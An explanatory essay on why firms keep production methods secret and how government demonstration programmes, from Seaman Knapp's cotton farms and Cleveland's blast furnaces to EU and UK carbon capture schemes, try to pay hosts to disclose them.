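# How government-funded demonstration programmes spread practices that firms would otherwise keep private

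## Demonstration programmes and the reasons firms keep methods private

A demonstration programme is a publicly funded scheme in which someone uses a practice under working conditions so that others can learn from it. The US federal government backed one at Freeport, Texas, where a plant desalinated water by a process that other operators were meant to adopt. The process wasn't ready, so engineers kept developing it while the plant ran. They improved its performance, but their work repeatedly interrupted operations. Potential builders of similar plants took the interruptions as a sign that the process was unreliable, and none of them copied it. The case comes from the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Role of Demonstrations in Federal R&D Policy* (1978), which four RAND Corporation researchers wrote for the US Congress.

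The RAND researchers defined a demonstration as a project that operates an innovation at or near full scale in a realistic environment, either to help a government form a policy or to promote the innovation's use. They judged projects meant to promote use by diffusion, meaning whether people beyond the site adopted the innovation. Freeport failed by that criterion, regardless of how much its engineers learned.

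The host is the firm, plant or laboratory that shows its practice. A rival is a firm that competes with the host and could gain by copying it. Governments sometimes single out an existing business, an exemplar firm, as a model for others. Sometimes they build or pay for a model plant, which is meant to be copied and may have no trade secrets of its own. In a subsidised demonstration, a government pays an existing host some or all of the cost of running a practice in its own operations and attaches conditions about what others may learn. These forms overlap, but the host has much more to lose in some than in others. A government can let anyone into its own plant, whereas an exemplar firm could lose customers to rivals, and the method that made it worth singling out may be the one it least wants to share.

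Demonstration programmes differ from several policies that look similar. A research grant pays people to find something out, and the result may never leave the laboratory; a demonstration comes later, when operating staff take over from researchers. A patent requires the inventor to disclose the invention in return for a monopoly on its commercial use, as Jaffe (1996) notes in a study of how knowledge leaks between firms. Rivals can therefore read the patent but may not copy the invention, whereas a demonstration is meant to be copied. A training course can teach a method without showing anyone what it costs when a machine breaks down or an order is late. A legal mandate compels firms to use a practice, while visitors to a demonstration are free not to adopt it.

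### Why a firm keeps a method to itself

Suppose every manufacturer of a product makes a unit for 100 and sells it for about that, until one finds a way to make it for 90. That firm earns an extra 10 a unit for as long as the others don't know how. Once they learn, competition pushes the price down towards 90, and the gain passes to customers. A host's disclosure loss is the profit it expects to lose because rivals copy what it reveals. The size of this loss depends on how long the method would have kept the host ahead. If rivals would have worked it out in two years anyway, the host loses only two years of extra margin. Some of the benefit, called a spillover, will also reach firms that neither took part in the programme nor paid for what they learned from it.

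Patents often protect processes poorly. Anybody can buy a competitor's product and take it apart, but a process runs inside a factory, where the patent owner may never find out that somebody else is using it. The patent also discloses the idea to competitors, who may find a legal way around it. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, quote a chemical company executive who asked, "Will a patent teach our competitors and give the shop away?"

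The firm could try to sell the method instead, but Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) explains why the market for such information works badly. A buyer cannot tell what a piece of information is worth to him until he has it, and by then he has acquired it for nothing. If the owner of a better dyeing process describes it vaguely to another dyer, he won't offer much, but if she describes it precisely, he can go home and try it without paying. Even a buyer who pays can end her monopoly, because he can reproduce the information at little or no cost.

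Arrow allowed an exception for sellers who keep enforceable rights over the use of their information, since they can show it first and charge for it afterwards. But where those rights are incomplete, buyers may base their offers on what similar information has been worth on average. An owner whose method is much better than average will then find the offers too low and will probably keep the method private.

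The firm's remaining option is to use the method in-house, which Arrow also thought wasteful. Passing information on costs very little, so society would do best if everybody had it, and the owner may not be the firm best able to exploit it. But free distribution leaves no reward for the work of finding the method. In a demonstration programme, the government gets round this by paying the host and letting rivals see the method for free. The method is still hard to price, because an official has to decide what it is worth before the host has revealed it.

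### How much firms rely on secrecy

In 1994 Cohen and his colleagues sampled 3,240 research laboratories belonging to US manufacturing firms. They received 1,478 replies, a response rate of 54% after excluding ineligible laboratories, and analysed 1,165 cases after dropping the smallest businesses. For each means of protection, laboratory managers estimated the share of their innovations over the previous three years for which it had effectively protected the firm's competitive advantage. The table gives the average shares.

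| Means of protection | Product innovations (%) | Process innovations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 51.0 | 50.6 |
| Lead time over competitors | 52.8 | 38.4 |
| Manufacturing facilities and know-how | 45.6 | 43.0 |
| Sales and service | 42.7 | 30.7 |
| Patents | 34.8 | 23.3 |
| Other legal means | 20.7 | 15.4 |

Secrecy is clearly the most effective way to protect processes, scoring more than twice as high as patents, but its effectiveness varies widely by industry. It protected 68% of process innovations in drugs and 76% in a group of miscellaneous chemicals, against 34% in cars and trucks and 20% in printing and publishing. A government that wants chemical firms to share their processes is therefore asking them to give up more than printers would.

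The managers also gave their reasons for the most recent case in which they decided not to patent an invention. Disclosure was a reason for 47% of them, and 24% called it the most important. Nearly half of these managers hesitated to disclose an invention even when a patent would have given them a legal monopoly, so there is little reason to expect them to show one to visitors with nothing in return.

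The 50.6% is an average share of innovations, not the share of firms that rely on secrecy, and a minor adjustment has the same weight in it as a breakthrough. Managers decided for themselves what counted as effective. Research laboratories answered the survey, and its questions were about innovations, so it probably missed many shop-floor routines that nobody recorded as innovations. These routines are often what a visitor most wants to see.

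Firms' ratings of secrecy have also differed over time and between countries. In a 1983 survey, secrecy ranked first or second as a way to protect processes in 12 of 33 industries, and in 1994 it did so in 31 of the same 33. The two surveys used different scales, and Cohen and colleagues did not know why secrecy's ranking had risen. When they and Japanese co-authors asked firms in Japan the same questions at about the same time, those firms rated secrecy the least effective of the major means of protection.

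### Proving that a method works and teaching how it is done

Know-how is the practical knowledge needed to make a method work. Some of it is recorded in drawings, recipes and machine settings. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing or watching and have not written down. Even if a firm restricts access to its manuals, an engineer who takes a job elsewhere still remembers what she learned. Trade secret law gives firms some protection against this, but Jaffe considered it extremely difficult to protect tacit knowledge about which approaches succeed and which fail.

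The tacit part of a method, which people cannot put into words, is a problem for a government that wants the method to spread. A disclosure duty, which requires the host to reveal specified information as a condition of public funding, can cover whatever somebody is able to state. It does little to spread the tacit part unless it also brings people to the site.

Two firms can visit the same demonstration plant and learn different amounts. Economists call a firm's ability to understand and use outside knowledge its absorptive capacity, and it depends a good deal on what the firm's employees already know. An engineer who has run a similar production line will notice an unusual valve setting that a newcomer would miss. She will also have a better idea of what to change at her own plant, which matters because a method seldom fits a new site exactly. Schools are an extreme case. According to the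 RAND researchers' study for the Office of Technology Assessment, significant innovation seemed to occur in a school only when people made major changes to suit local needs.

Some demonstrations set out to prove that a method works, and others to teach how to use it. Secrecy obstructs teaching far more than it obstructs proof. A host can prove that a method works without revealing it, by publishing costs, output and hours of operation and letting an inspector vouch for them. That may be all a regulator wants. The federal Refan programme, for instance, tested ways to make commercial jets quieter so that the aviation authorities could make better-informed decisions about noise rules. To teach the method, the host has to show the settings, the order of the steps and preferably the failures, which is the same information that gives it a lead over other firms.

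Proof that something works does give others a little useful information. Arrow imagined tests showing that a metal resists heat, which prompt another inventor to examine chemically related metals. The second inventor has used the discovery without paying for it or being taught anything by the first.

A method can also fail to spread after a successful demonstration if no company will sell it. In one American city, municipal staff designed a mechanised refuse truck that needed a smaller crew, and it was highly successful at the demonstration site. But no company that outfitted refuse trucks had taken part, nobody could find one to market the mechanism afterwards, and few other places adopted it.

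### The easy case: Seaman Knapp's farms

Seaman Knapp, a teacher of agriculture who later ran demonstration work for the US Department of Agriculture, learned early on that proof differs from teaching. As manager of a land company in Louisiana, he could not sell plots because local people told would-be settlers that the soil was too poor to farm. He subsidised a few good farmers from the Midwest, one in each township, and within two or three years their crops had shown that the land could be farmed.

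In 1902 the Department of Agriculture began running farms in the South with paid managers, a rural version of the model plant. Knapp doubted that the farms would work, since the aim was now to teach better ways of growing ordinary crops. He expected farmers to shrug and answer, "We could do that too if we had the government backing us." The remark comes from the University of Arkansas Cooperative Extension Service's *The History of Extension* (2002), which draws on the recollections of one of Knapp's agents.

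So in 1903 Knapp tried a different arrangement at Terrell, Texas. Walter Porter farmed about 70 acres of his own land according to Knapp's instructions and kept records of costs, yields and receipts, while businessmen in the town raised $900 to cover any loss. At the end of the year Porter estimated that he had made $700 more than his old practices would have brought him, though this was only one farm in one season. The arrangement was not yet strictly a government programme. Federal money arrived in January 1904, because the boll weevil, a beetle that destroys cotton, was ruining farms across southern Texas, though it had not reached Terrell when Porter planted. Knapp received $27,000 to spread the approach. Farmers who joined agreed in writing to follow his instructions and to report their yields and costs, which was a simple disclosure duty. About 7,000 enrolled in the first year.

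The government sold Knapp's (1904) eight-page *Work of community demonstration farm at Terrell, Tex* for five cents, so the written part of the know-how was almost free. But Knapp (1910) admitted in *Demonstration Work on Southern Farms* that printed material sometimes failed to change what farmers did. His agents therefore tried to visit each demonstration farm once a month, and between 30 and 100 farmers a year came to look at each one. He kept the lessons to a few common crops so that visitors could understand the comparison at a glance, even with little absorptive capacity.

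The hosts probably let visitors in mainly because one neighbour's larger crop barely lowers the price of cotton. Suppose there are a million equal cotton farms (an invented number) and buyers spend a fixed sum on cotton each year. If one neighbour copies the host and doubles his crop, total supply rises by one part in a million, and a host who sells $1,000 of cotton loses a tenth of a cent. If 100 visitors do the same, he loses ten cents. In a market with only two equal firms and the same fixed spending, a rival that doubles its output raises total supply by half, which cuts the price and the host's revenue by a third. Cotton prices would also fall if every farmer doubled his crop, but no single farmer could prevent that by keeping visitors out.

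Porter had no secret of his own to give away, because the method was Knapp's. Once the weevil came, a host could also gain from being copied, since Knapp expected much less damage if all growers followed the plan. The townspeople who put up money had reasons to want the method to spread too. Merchants and bankers lent against the cotton crop, and one hardware dealer in Arkansas sold two carloads of a new cultivator the year after the demonstration farms in his county had used it.

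Baer, Johnson and Merrow (1976), in *Analysis of Federally Funded Demonstration Projects*, concluded that spreading information was not a serious problem. That is easy to understand for farms like Porter's, but a firm with a guarded process and a handful of competitors is in a different position. For its method to spread, the host must first agree, which broadly means that what it receives must outweigh its disclosure loss. The contract must then set out what the host will reveal and to whom. Next, the know-how must reach rivals through documents, visits or employees who change jobs. Finally, rivals must adopt the method at their own expense and in plants unlike the host's. Any of these steps can fail. For example, a chemical company could take the money and fulfil its contract with a report on yields and running costs that leaves its competitors no better able to run the process.

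## When a firm will accept public money to open its methods

A firm will agree to be a host if:

S + B ≥ L

S is the subsidy, B is the private benefit of opening up, and L is the expected disclosure loss.

The value of a subsidy to the host firm is the grant minus the extra costs of the demonstration, such as guides for visitors, record-keeping and lost production. A grant of 4 million that adds 1 million in such costs is worth 3 million to the host.

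The private benefit is whatever else the host gains by opening up. A good demonstration can improve its reputation with customers and engineers it would like to hire. Plant owners may repaint the building, announce tours at an industry meeting and give visitors a free lunch, which von Hippel takes as a sign that the owners expect something in return (*Democratizing Innovation*, 2005). Visitors may let the host see their own plants. Suppliers may build the host's improvement into their standard machines, so the host no longer has to make special parts itself. IBM, the first firm to connect the elements of a chip with copper instead of aluminium, eventually revealed a good deal about the process to its equipment suppliers and rivals. A host can also gain if its way of working becomes the standard, since this can enlarge the market for everybody. Von Hippel's *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988)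 gives the example of compact audio discs, and suggests that rivals can also gain from sharing what they know about safety hazards such as dioxin.

To estimate its disclosure loss, a host would work out how much the demonstration raises the chance that each rival copies it. It would multiply each increase by the profit it would lose if that rival copied, then add the results. Only the increase counts, because many secrets get out anyway. Von Hippel cites Edwin Mansfield, who studied 100 American firms and found that details of a new product or process generally leaked within about a year. A host's lead probably lasts longer than that, because competitors who know the details may still be unable to run the process. But another firm that knows something similar and has less to lose may give the secret away first.

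### A worked example

In this invented example, a host firm has four rivals. Each rival that copies the host's method costs the host 1.5 million in profit, gains 2 million for itself and saves customers 1 million. The host expects 1 million in private benefits. The demonstration can either teach visitors enough for all four rivals to copy the method, or let them watch the process without learning the settings, in which case only two rivals succeed.

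| Amounts in millions | All four rivals copy | Two rivals copy |
|---|---|---|
| Host's disclosure loss | 6 | 3 |
| Host's private benefits | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest subsidy the host will accept | 5 | 2 |
| Gain to rivals and customers | 12 | 6 |
| Net gain to everybody, including taxpayers | 7 | 4 |

The 5 million subsidy is well spent, since other people gain 12 million from it. But the weaker demonstration produces larger gains per million of subsidy, 3 million against 2.4 million. An official who compares programmes by that ratio will prefer the weaker one, even though spending another 3 million would have brought rivals and customers a further 6 million.

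A firm that was sure nobody could copy its methods would host a demonstration without payment. So the cheaper a host is to recruit, the less its demonstration may teach. Knapp's cotton farmers were one exception. They were cheap to recruit because a neighbour's success barely affected them, and visitors could still learn the whole method. An official who is quoted a low price therefore has to find out whether copying is harmless to the host or impossible.

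The inequality covers only the host's decision to sign. Once the host has received a flat 5 million, it gains 1.5 million for every rival it keeps from copying the method, so it has a strong reason to teach badly. The government could instead pay the host more than 1.5 million for each rival that adopts the method. At 1.6 million each, the host would want all four rivals to succeed, and the government would pay 6.4 million if they did. Officials would have to verify which rivals had really adopted the method. The usual alternative is to put a disclosure duty in the contract and enforce it.

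### Why flat grants attract methods not worth hiding

Suppose a government offers every host 3 million, and each firm expects 1 million in private benefits. A firm with a disclosure loss of 1 million accepts, though it would have opened its method without the grant. A firm with a disclosure loss of 6 million needs a grant of 5 million, so it declines. Economists call this adverse selection. The government can't tell the firms apart, so it makes them all the same offer, and the firms it most wants turn it down.

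Here the grant makes a difference only to firms that would lose between 1 million and 4 million by sharing their methods. Firms that would lose less would share without the grant, and those that would lose more will keep their methods private even if offered it.

Raising the grant to 5 million would bring in the firm with the 6 million loss. But the other firm would take 5 million too, so the government would spend 10 million to open one method that it couldn't have had for free. It could ask firms how much they expect to lose, but they have good reason to exaggerate, and officials can't check the answer without seeing the method first, which is Arrow's problem again. Competitive bidding makes the problem worse if the lowest bid wins, because the firms with the least to hide can afford to bid lowest.

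A firm may lose little by opening a good method. But among firms that face similar competition, those with the most to lose probably have the best methods, so programmes will tend to collect methods that weren't worth hiding. This is deduced from the inequality, not measured. The closest evidence comes from how engineers decide what to tell competitors when nobody is paying them to share.

### What engineers tell competitors for nothing

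Von Hippel interviewed managers, mostly by telephone, at eleven US steel minimill firms, which melt scrap in electric furnaces instead of making steel from ore. He chose the four largest firms and six others at random, then added Quanex, which some managers had described as an exception. Ten of the eleven routinely traded proprietary know-how about their processes, sometimes with direct rivals. Some trained competitors' workers for free or sent their own people to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

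A trade typically began when an engineer with a problem phoned somebody at another firm whom he had met at a conference. The second engineer kept the answer to himself if he judged it vital to his own firm's competitive position. If it was merely useful, and the caller seemed likely to know something worth having later, he helped, and might even run a special computer simulation for him. Nobody kept accounts, but the caller knew he owed a favour. One would expect firms that apply for a flat grant to be selective in much the same way, sharing methods that aren't worth hiding and holding back the rest.

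Their judgement wasn't perfect. One firm that usually shared its know-how kept a small rolling innovation to itself for several years and earned an extra $140 a ton, because no other minimill could roll a shape that some customers wanted. (For scale, a ton of wire rod, a common minimill product, cost about $284 to make in 1981.) Then its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at an industry meeting, and the sales department was furious. The inequality treats a firm as a single decision-maker, but the engineer who shares know-how may not be the person who has to explain the lost sales.

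In von Hippel's explanation, R is the profit a firm makes from a piece of know-how once its trading partner has it too, and ΔR is the extra profit it makes while the partner doesn't. Suppose two firms each have one piece that the other lacks. If both keep their know-how private, each earns R + ΔR. If they swap, each has two pieces but no lead over the other in either, and earns 2R. Swapping is therefore better for both firms if R is greater than ΔR. With R at 3 and ΔR at 1 (invented numbers), each firm earns 6 by swapping and 4 by keeping its know-how private. With ΔR at 5, each still earns 6 by swapping but 8 by keeping its know-how private.

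Even when both firms gain from swapping know-how, a firm would do best in a single round by taking the other's and giving nothing back, which would earn it 7 in the first case. Firms therefore have good reason to trade only with people who will need help again. Chaparral, one of the four largest minimills, refused visitors from firms that wouldn't admit its own people.

Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they exchanged most know-how freely, but stopped when a competition for an important government contract was near and resumed after the award. The know-how itself had not changed, but a competitor that could normally work it out alone had no time to do so before the deadline. ΔR, the extra profit a firm earns by keeping know-how to itself, therefore rose for a few months. A government that asks such firms to open their methods just before it awards a large contract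 will probably have to pay much more than it would a year later.

Makers of powdered metals and of klenow, a biological enzyme, rarely or never traded know-how. Quanex, a specialty steel maker, said that secrecy was normal among its competitors. It also said that it had nothing to learn from other minimills, though some of them disagreed. Electric and gas utilities, which serve different regions and so don't compete, shared a great deal. These cases fit the explanation, but von Hippel called his evidence from outside the minimills anecdotal. Even at the minimills, he could not check what managers told him about their own trading.

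If he is right, a grant to show low-value know-how to firms that already trade it mostly pays for conversations that would have happened anyway. The grant can do more for outsiders, such as a new firm with nothing to offer in return. But a host that shows its method to everybody can no longer trade it, so its private benefit shrinks and the subsidy has to rise to compensate. Where ΔR is greater than R, engineers don't trade, so public money could bring out know-how that would otherwise stay private. ΔR is then what the host loses by disclosing its method to one rival, and the host will want at least that much for each rival that learns the method, minus its private benefits.

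### Cleveland's blast furnaces

Ironmasters in Cleveland, a district in north-east England, seem to have told everybody the design of their new blast furnaces and how well they performed. *Collective invention* (Allen, 1983) gave the practice its name. Competing firms release technical details of their new plants to each other and to anyone who might enter the industry. In Cleveland, the next firm to build a furnace went a little further in whichever direction had cut costs, then released its own results. The information spread through engineering societies, journals, plant visits and conversation.

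According to *Collective Inventions*, Nuvolari's review of research on such cases, the furnaces grew from 50 to 80 feet between 1850 and 1875, and the temperature of the air blown into them rose from 600 to 1,400 degrees Fahrenheit. Both changes saved a great deal of fuel. The district made 275,000 tons of iron in 1854, or 9% of British production, and 2 million tons in 1873, or 30%. In evidence to a parliamentary committee on patents in 1871, Eugene Schneider credited the district's growth to the local habit of telling neighbours and strangers what worked, and said that secretive districts seldom advanced quickly. He may have been right, but fast growth can also make firms more willing to share, and the output figures can't show which came first.

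Some of Allen's reasons for this openness also apply to a firm paid to host a demonstration. Contractors built the furnaces and consulting engineers moved from firm to firm, so an ironmaster who tried to keep a design secret would probably have failed. Managers may have enjoyed the reputation that an impressive furnace brought, even if it reduced profits somewhat. A firm could also gain from being copied if the improvement suited something it owned. For example, if a furnace worked best with local ore, the owner's ore mine would become more valuable each time somebody else built one.

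Allen still found it puzzling that firms would help potential entrants, who would push the price of iron down. Von Hippel doubted that they had, and thought it likely that the ironmasters traded know-how in private and published only what had lost its value or had never had much. It would be hard to tell from written records whether they did this or shared openly. A government that paid for disclosure in Cleveland would have gained nothing if Allen was right, but if von Hippel was right, it could have got firms to disclose what they held back, or to disclose it sooner.

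The government could usefully have subsidised riskier furnaces in Cleveland. Firms there spent little on research, as Nuvolari noted in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (2001), and they learned mainly from furnaces that somebody was going to build anyway, so they progressed in small steps. A subsidy might have persuaded one of them to build a furnace that was too big a gamble for a private owner. Its neighbours would probably have learned the results without any disclosure duty, so the government would not have had to pay extra for openness.

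### While the old technology still sets the price

A firm can also share its methods without losing profit when copying doesn't affect the price. Bessen and Nuvolari, in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents*, consider a period when some firms use a new technology and others still use the old one. Suppose two of the manufacturers in the earlier example, who make a unit for 100, can now make it for 90. The rest can't convert their plants, and the two can't yet expand to serve more than a small part of the market. Customers still need the old plants, so the price stays well above 90. If it settles at 98, the two firms earn 8 a unit. If one of them then cuts its cost to 85, it will earn 13 a unit whether or not it tells the other how, because the other was already selling everything it could make.

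A firm with the new technology earns P − c − r on each unit, where P is the market price, c is its running cost and r is the cost of its capital. P depends on the firms' total output. Sharing an improvement lowers another firm's c without raising that firm's output, so P doesn't change and the firm that shares loses nothing.

Sharing an improvement stops being harmless once the new plants can supply the whole market, even if nobody's method has changed. Competition then brings the price down to 90. A firm that has cut its cost to 85 earns 5 a unit if it keeps the improvement to itself. If it shares, the price falls to 85 and it earns nothing.

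The argument depends on the new plants having limited output, perhaps because few people know how to run them, and on competition being strong enough that no firm can move the price by itself. If firms can move the price, sharing may cost them money even while the old plants are still running. This is a serious limitation for demonstration programmes, because industries with few competitors often have the most closely guarded methods.

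Even when a firm loses nothing by sharing, it may earn more by licensing. If the firm in the example licensed its improvement and split the saving of 5 equally with the other firm, it would collect 2.5 on every unit the other made. Bessen and Nuvolari think that firms give up these fees when licences are too much trouble to negotiate, especially if each expects a series of improvements from the other. Where licensing is easy, a host should count the lost fees as part of its disclosure loss.

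The idea has been tested on three nineteenth-century industries, including cotton weaving. In 1817 a power loom designed by William Gilmour, an immigrant mechanic, was running in New England. He didn't patent it. He charged another mechanic $10 for the drawings, and cotton manufacturers later raised $1,500 to reward him. Power looms still competed with handlooms and with heavily taxed British cloth, so a mill could earn far more by weaving than by guarding its designs. The Boston Manufacturing Company charged a one-time fee of $15 for a licence to use its loom, while each loom in its own mill earned more than $200 a year. By 1833 power looms had completely replaced handlooms for coarse cloth, and inventors patented all the significant inventions of the 1840s and 1850s.

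American makers of Bessemer steel, a cheap steel used mainly for railway rails, shared know-how through a group of patent owners. From 1866 the group licensed newcomers for $5,000 plus a royalty. A licensee got plans for a plant and could send two people to train at the group's works in Troy, New York. In return it had to open its own plant to the other members, which was a private version of a disclosure duty. Between 1867 and 1877 the gap between the price of a ton of steel rail and the price of the pig iron in it fell from $122 to $27. In 1877 the mills formed a new group that excluded newcomers. By then American Bessemer steel accounted for 57% of all rails, up from less than 1% ten years earlier. Iron rails still had a large share of the market, so the mills stopped sharing somewhat earlier than the model implies.

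Cornish mine owners had paid the firm of Boulton and Watt a third of what they saved on fuel by using its steam engines, and many came to resent the payments. From 1811 the owners published monthly reports on how well each engine pumped and how it worked. Cornwall's share of British steam-engine patents was about 9% up to 1812 and under 1% over the next forty years, although its engineers were then among the best in the world. The mines sold their copper and tin at world prices, which were well above their own costs. But Cornwall produced about two-thirds of the world's copper in the 1820s, so its mines as a group could have moved the price. The model fits only because there were few good sites, which limited how far the mines could expand.

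Bessen and Nuvolari chose industries whose firms were already known for sharing, so their cases can't show how often firms kept secrets in the same conditions. The timing in weaving and steel is better evidence, although Bessen and Nuvolari accept that other causes probably contributed to the change among the weaving mills.

If the model is broadly right, a government that pays for disclosure while the old technology still sets the price will often pay firms to reveal what they would have revealed anyway. It would do better to spend the money on people who can build and run the new machines. Both the cotton mills and the steelworks were short of them, and Gilmour couldn't get his own loom to work until a weaver with experience of English looms showed him how. Once the old technology has gone, a subsidy is more likely to change what firms reveal, but they will ask for much more money.

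A government could try to avoid the higher price by signing hosts up early and requiring them to stay open for ten years. The hosts would foresee the risk and charge for it, though probably less than they would demand once it had materialised. But early methods are often unfinished, and showing them too soon may put visitors off, as it did at Freeport.

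## What funding contracts oblige firms to disclose

Once a firm agrees to host a demonstration, the government must decide whether to pay when the contract is signed, when the plant starts up, or when visitors have learned the method. If it pays on signature and the host then publishes a vague report, officials have no money left to withhold. Paying for each rival that adopts the method would avoid this, but the host would have to fund the demonstration until then and might well refuse.

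In the silk trade of eighteenth-century Lyon, inventors earned rewards for teaching their techniques to others. *The Economics of Open Technology* (Foray and Hilaire Perez, 2006) treats the trade as a case of openly shared technology. Paying for lessons makes disclosure easier to check than paying for a description. An official who reads about a new loom can't tell whether the inventor left out a step, but he can ask the pupils whether they can work it. This suits a technique that one person can teach in a workshop, but it would be harder to apply to a plant that takes years to build, where there is nothing to teach until it runs.

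Alessandro Nuvolari and Francesco Rullani, in a chapter of St.Amant and Still's *Handbook of Research on Open Source Software* (2007), list Lyon's silk industry and Cleveland's blast furnaces as examples of collective invention. The two cases differ because Lyon's inventors earned something by sharing their knowledge, while nobody paid Cleveland's ironmasters to share theirs.

The Prussian government gave manufacturers their rewards in advance, as machines. In the 1820s an official named P.C.W. Beuth ran the kingdom's technical office, its trade school and an association for promoting industry. His staff obtained machines from abroad, mainly from Britain, which had banned their export. They tested each machine and, if it lived up to its reputation, had copies built and gave them to manufacturers, partly as prizes and partly to spread the better method (Miyashita 2006, *P.C.W.Beuthと技術導入*,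 "P.C.W. Beuth and the Introduction of Technology"). In 1827 Beuth announced in the association's journal that one such gift, a machine for cleaning cotton, had gone to a Mr Werth in Bonn, and that Prussian manufacturers could see it at his spinning mill.

The journal also printed detailed engravings, including one that showed every part of a cotton machine separately, so that readers could build their own. Prussian manufacturers needed such drawings. A manufacturer who ordered an English cloth-washing machine from a millwright got a washtub, because none of the many books that mentioned the machine had accurate drawings of it.

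Beuth could get firms to share methods at little expense because the secrets weren't Prussian. Werth, like Knapp's farmer in Texas, was showing somebody else's method, and nobody compensated the British makers. Beuth also preferred gifts to import patents, which gave an exclusive right to whoever first brought a foreign technique into the country. He argued that manufacturers would compete if the government encouraged an improvement in many places at once. A government can't use this approach when the method it wants to spread belongs to one of its own firms.

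The US Congress instead offered prestige through the *Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Improvement Act of 1987*, which created a medal for organisations that manage quality well. One of the Act's findings, reproduced by NIST, the federal standards institute, was that recognising such organisations would help by "providing an example to others". Winners agree to help other American organisations improve, but they may keep proprietary information private.

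Under the U.S. Code's *Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award* section, which was still in force in April 2026, the medal goes to organisations that have benefited the country through "the effective practice of quality management". The government must make the award "periodically", which doesn't guarantee one in any particular year. Winners receive the medal for results they have already achieved, before they have taught anyone else their methods. They also decide for themselves what is proprietary. A winner gives away little by explaining how its managers review customer complaints, and an audience from other industries may find the talk useful. A direct competitor that wants to know how the winner halved its scrap rate will probably learn less.

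### Terms for Europe's carbon capture plants

Carbon capture and storage separates carbon dioxide from the exhaust of a power station or factory and stores it underground. In 2008 EU leaders called for up to 12 commercial-scale demonstration plants by 2015, and a 2009 law required the projects to share knowledge. The European Commission asked ZEP, a coalition of power companies, oil companies, equipment makers, researchers and environmental groups, to propose how this should work. ZEP published its proposal, *EU Demonstration Programme for CO2 Capture and Storage (CCS)*, in October 2009. RWE, Shell and Siemens had seats on ZEP's advisory council, so firms that might host the projects helped draft the terms for sharing knowledge from them.

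ZEP sorted knowledge by audience, subject and level of detail. The five audiences were firms that contributed to the programme, firms that didn't, research institutes, governments, and the public together with campaign groups. The five subjects were technical performance, costs, project management, environmental impact, and health and safety. Most subjects had three levels of detail, called aggregated, medium and detailed. The duty to disclose would apply only to the parts of a project that received EU money.

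For technical performance, the aggregated level includes how reliably the plant ran and how much carbon dioxide it captured. The medium level adds separate averages for capture, transport and storage. The detailed level covers single units, such as the one that separates oxygen from air, with their design, operating range, and losses during start-up and shut-down. An engineer who wanted to copy the plant would need the detailed level. For health and safety, the aggregated level gives only the number of incidents per hour of operation. The detailed level gives the location and cause of each incident and what the host did about it, and also covers near misses.

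Detailed costs were withheld from everyone. ZEP thought investors could make decisions from the cost of each step and ask suppliers for quotations when they had a specific plant in mind. It also noted that competition law limits the cost information firms may share, because competitors who know each other's costs can fix prices more easily.

ZEP concluded that hosts could share everything the five audiences wanted except some detailed technical information. Patents protect part of this information, mainly designs and operating ranges, and the owner decides whether to license them. The rest is know-how that the host can't patent, mainly data on how the process performs. The host can't charge for this know-how once it is public, so ZEP would have let hosts withhold any data that a competitor could use to work out the process. It warned that without such protection companies might not risk putting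 forward their best technology, the same adverse selection that flat grants cause.

The table compares what ZEP's terms would have given a firm in the programme with what they would have given a rival outside it.

| What the host has | Firm in the programme | Rival outside the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised report | Receives it | Receives it |
| Workshops and site visits for experts | Can attend | Cannot attend |
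| Detailed engineering insights | Only under a confidentiality agreement, and only if it doesn't compete with the host | None |
| Patented designs | Can read them, but needs a licence to use them | Can read them, but needs a licence to use them |
| Data that would allow reverse engineering | None | None |

A rival outside the programme would therefore have learned whether the plant worked and roughly how well, but much less about how to build one. Even by joining the programme, a maker of capture units couldn't have learned the details of a competitor's unit, though an oil company that stores carbon dioxide could have.

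Firms with comparable projects elsewhere could have joined the workshops if they shared their own knowledge in return. Firms in developing countries could have given less than they received, provided they respected intellectual property. As with the steel minimills, a new firm with nothing to offer would have been left out, and would have received only the standardised report. ZEP also accepted that hosts couldn't feasibly share some things, such as tacit knowledge.

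For patented technology, ZEP proposed a duty to license. Each applicant would have given the Commission a confidential plan for introducing its technology in China, South Africa, India, Indonesia, Russia and any other market it expected to enter. The plan would have been an enforceable part of the grant agreement. If a company failed to carry out its plan within a reasonable time without a good excuse, the Commission could have used what ZEP called Diffusion Rights. These resemble the US government's march-in rights, which allow it in some circumstances to make the owner of a publicly funded invention license it to others.

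Under the Diffusion Rights, a foreign government or company that wanted a licence would have had to show that it needed the technology and that the owner was unreasonably refusing to license it. The licence would have been valid only in the applicant's country. ZEP suggested that the Rights could also include a set number of licences for other companies in the EU, at full market rates. Its environmental members wanted cheaper licences for poorer countries in some cases, because the public was paying for so much of the work.

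A duty to license at the market rate probably wouldn't have deterred many firms, because the fee makes up for much of what a host loses by being copied. It would also have been of limited use to rivals, who would have paid full price for permission to use a design and might still have lacked the know-how to make it work.

### What the British competitions published

The UK government held two competitions to build a full CCS plant and cancelled both. The first ran from 2007 to 2011. In the second, which opened in April 2012, the government shortlisted Shell's project at Peterhead in Scotland and Capture Power's White Rose project. It paid for front-end engineering design on both projects, the detailed planning that comes before a decision to build, but cancelled the competition in November 2015, mainly because of the cost.

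The two projects had nevertheless delivered 86 reports, called Key Knowledge Deliverables, under their design contracts, and anybody can read them in the government's online collection, *Carbon capture and storage (CCS)* (2015). The government had published a similar set in 2012 from two earlier projects, Kingsnorth and Longannet. Before the cancellation, the government had agreed with each of the two later projects what it could release, according to *Technical lessons learned from the UK CCS Commercialisation Programme (2012-2015)* (2016) by IEAGHG, a research programme of the International Energy Agency. Shell and Capture Power would have had much less reason to agree once the government had withdrawn its support for the plants.

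The published reports leave out proprietary information. At a workshop in September 2016, someone suggested that the authors had worded them so carefully that an attentive reader might learn something from the phrasing or the omissions. Such a reader probably already knows a good deal about carbon capture. A firm new to the field, with little absorptive capacity, will see only that information is missing.

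People from the two projects also explained at the workshop why some of the designs were worse than they could have been. The competition's accounting rules required Peterhead to keep its CCS generation clearly separate from the rest of the power station, so the engineers had to specify a custom-made steam turbine that was smaller and less efficient. White Rose planned a boiler about half the normal commercial size, which raised its costs. Its engineers also ran out of time to work out how to stop about 2% of the carbon dioxide from escaping at one stage. A rival with only the drawings might copy a compromise without knowing it was one. A useful disclosure duty would therefore cover the reasons for a design as well as the design.

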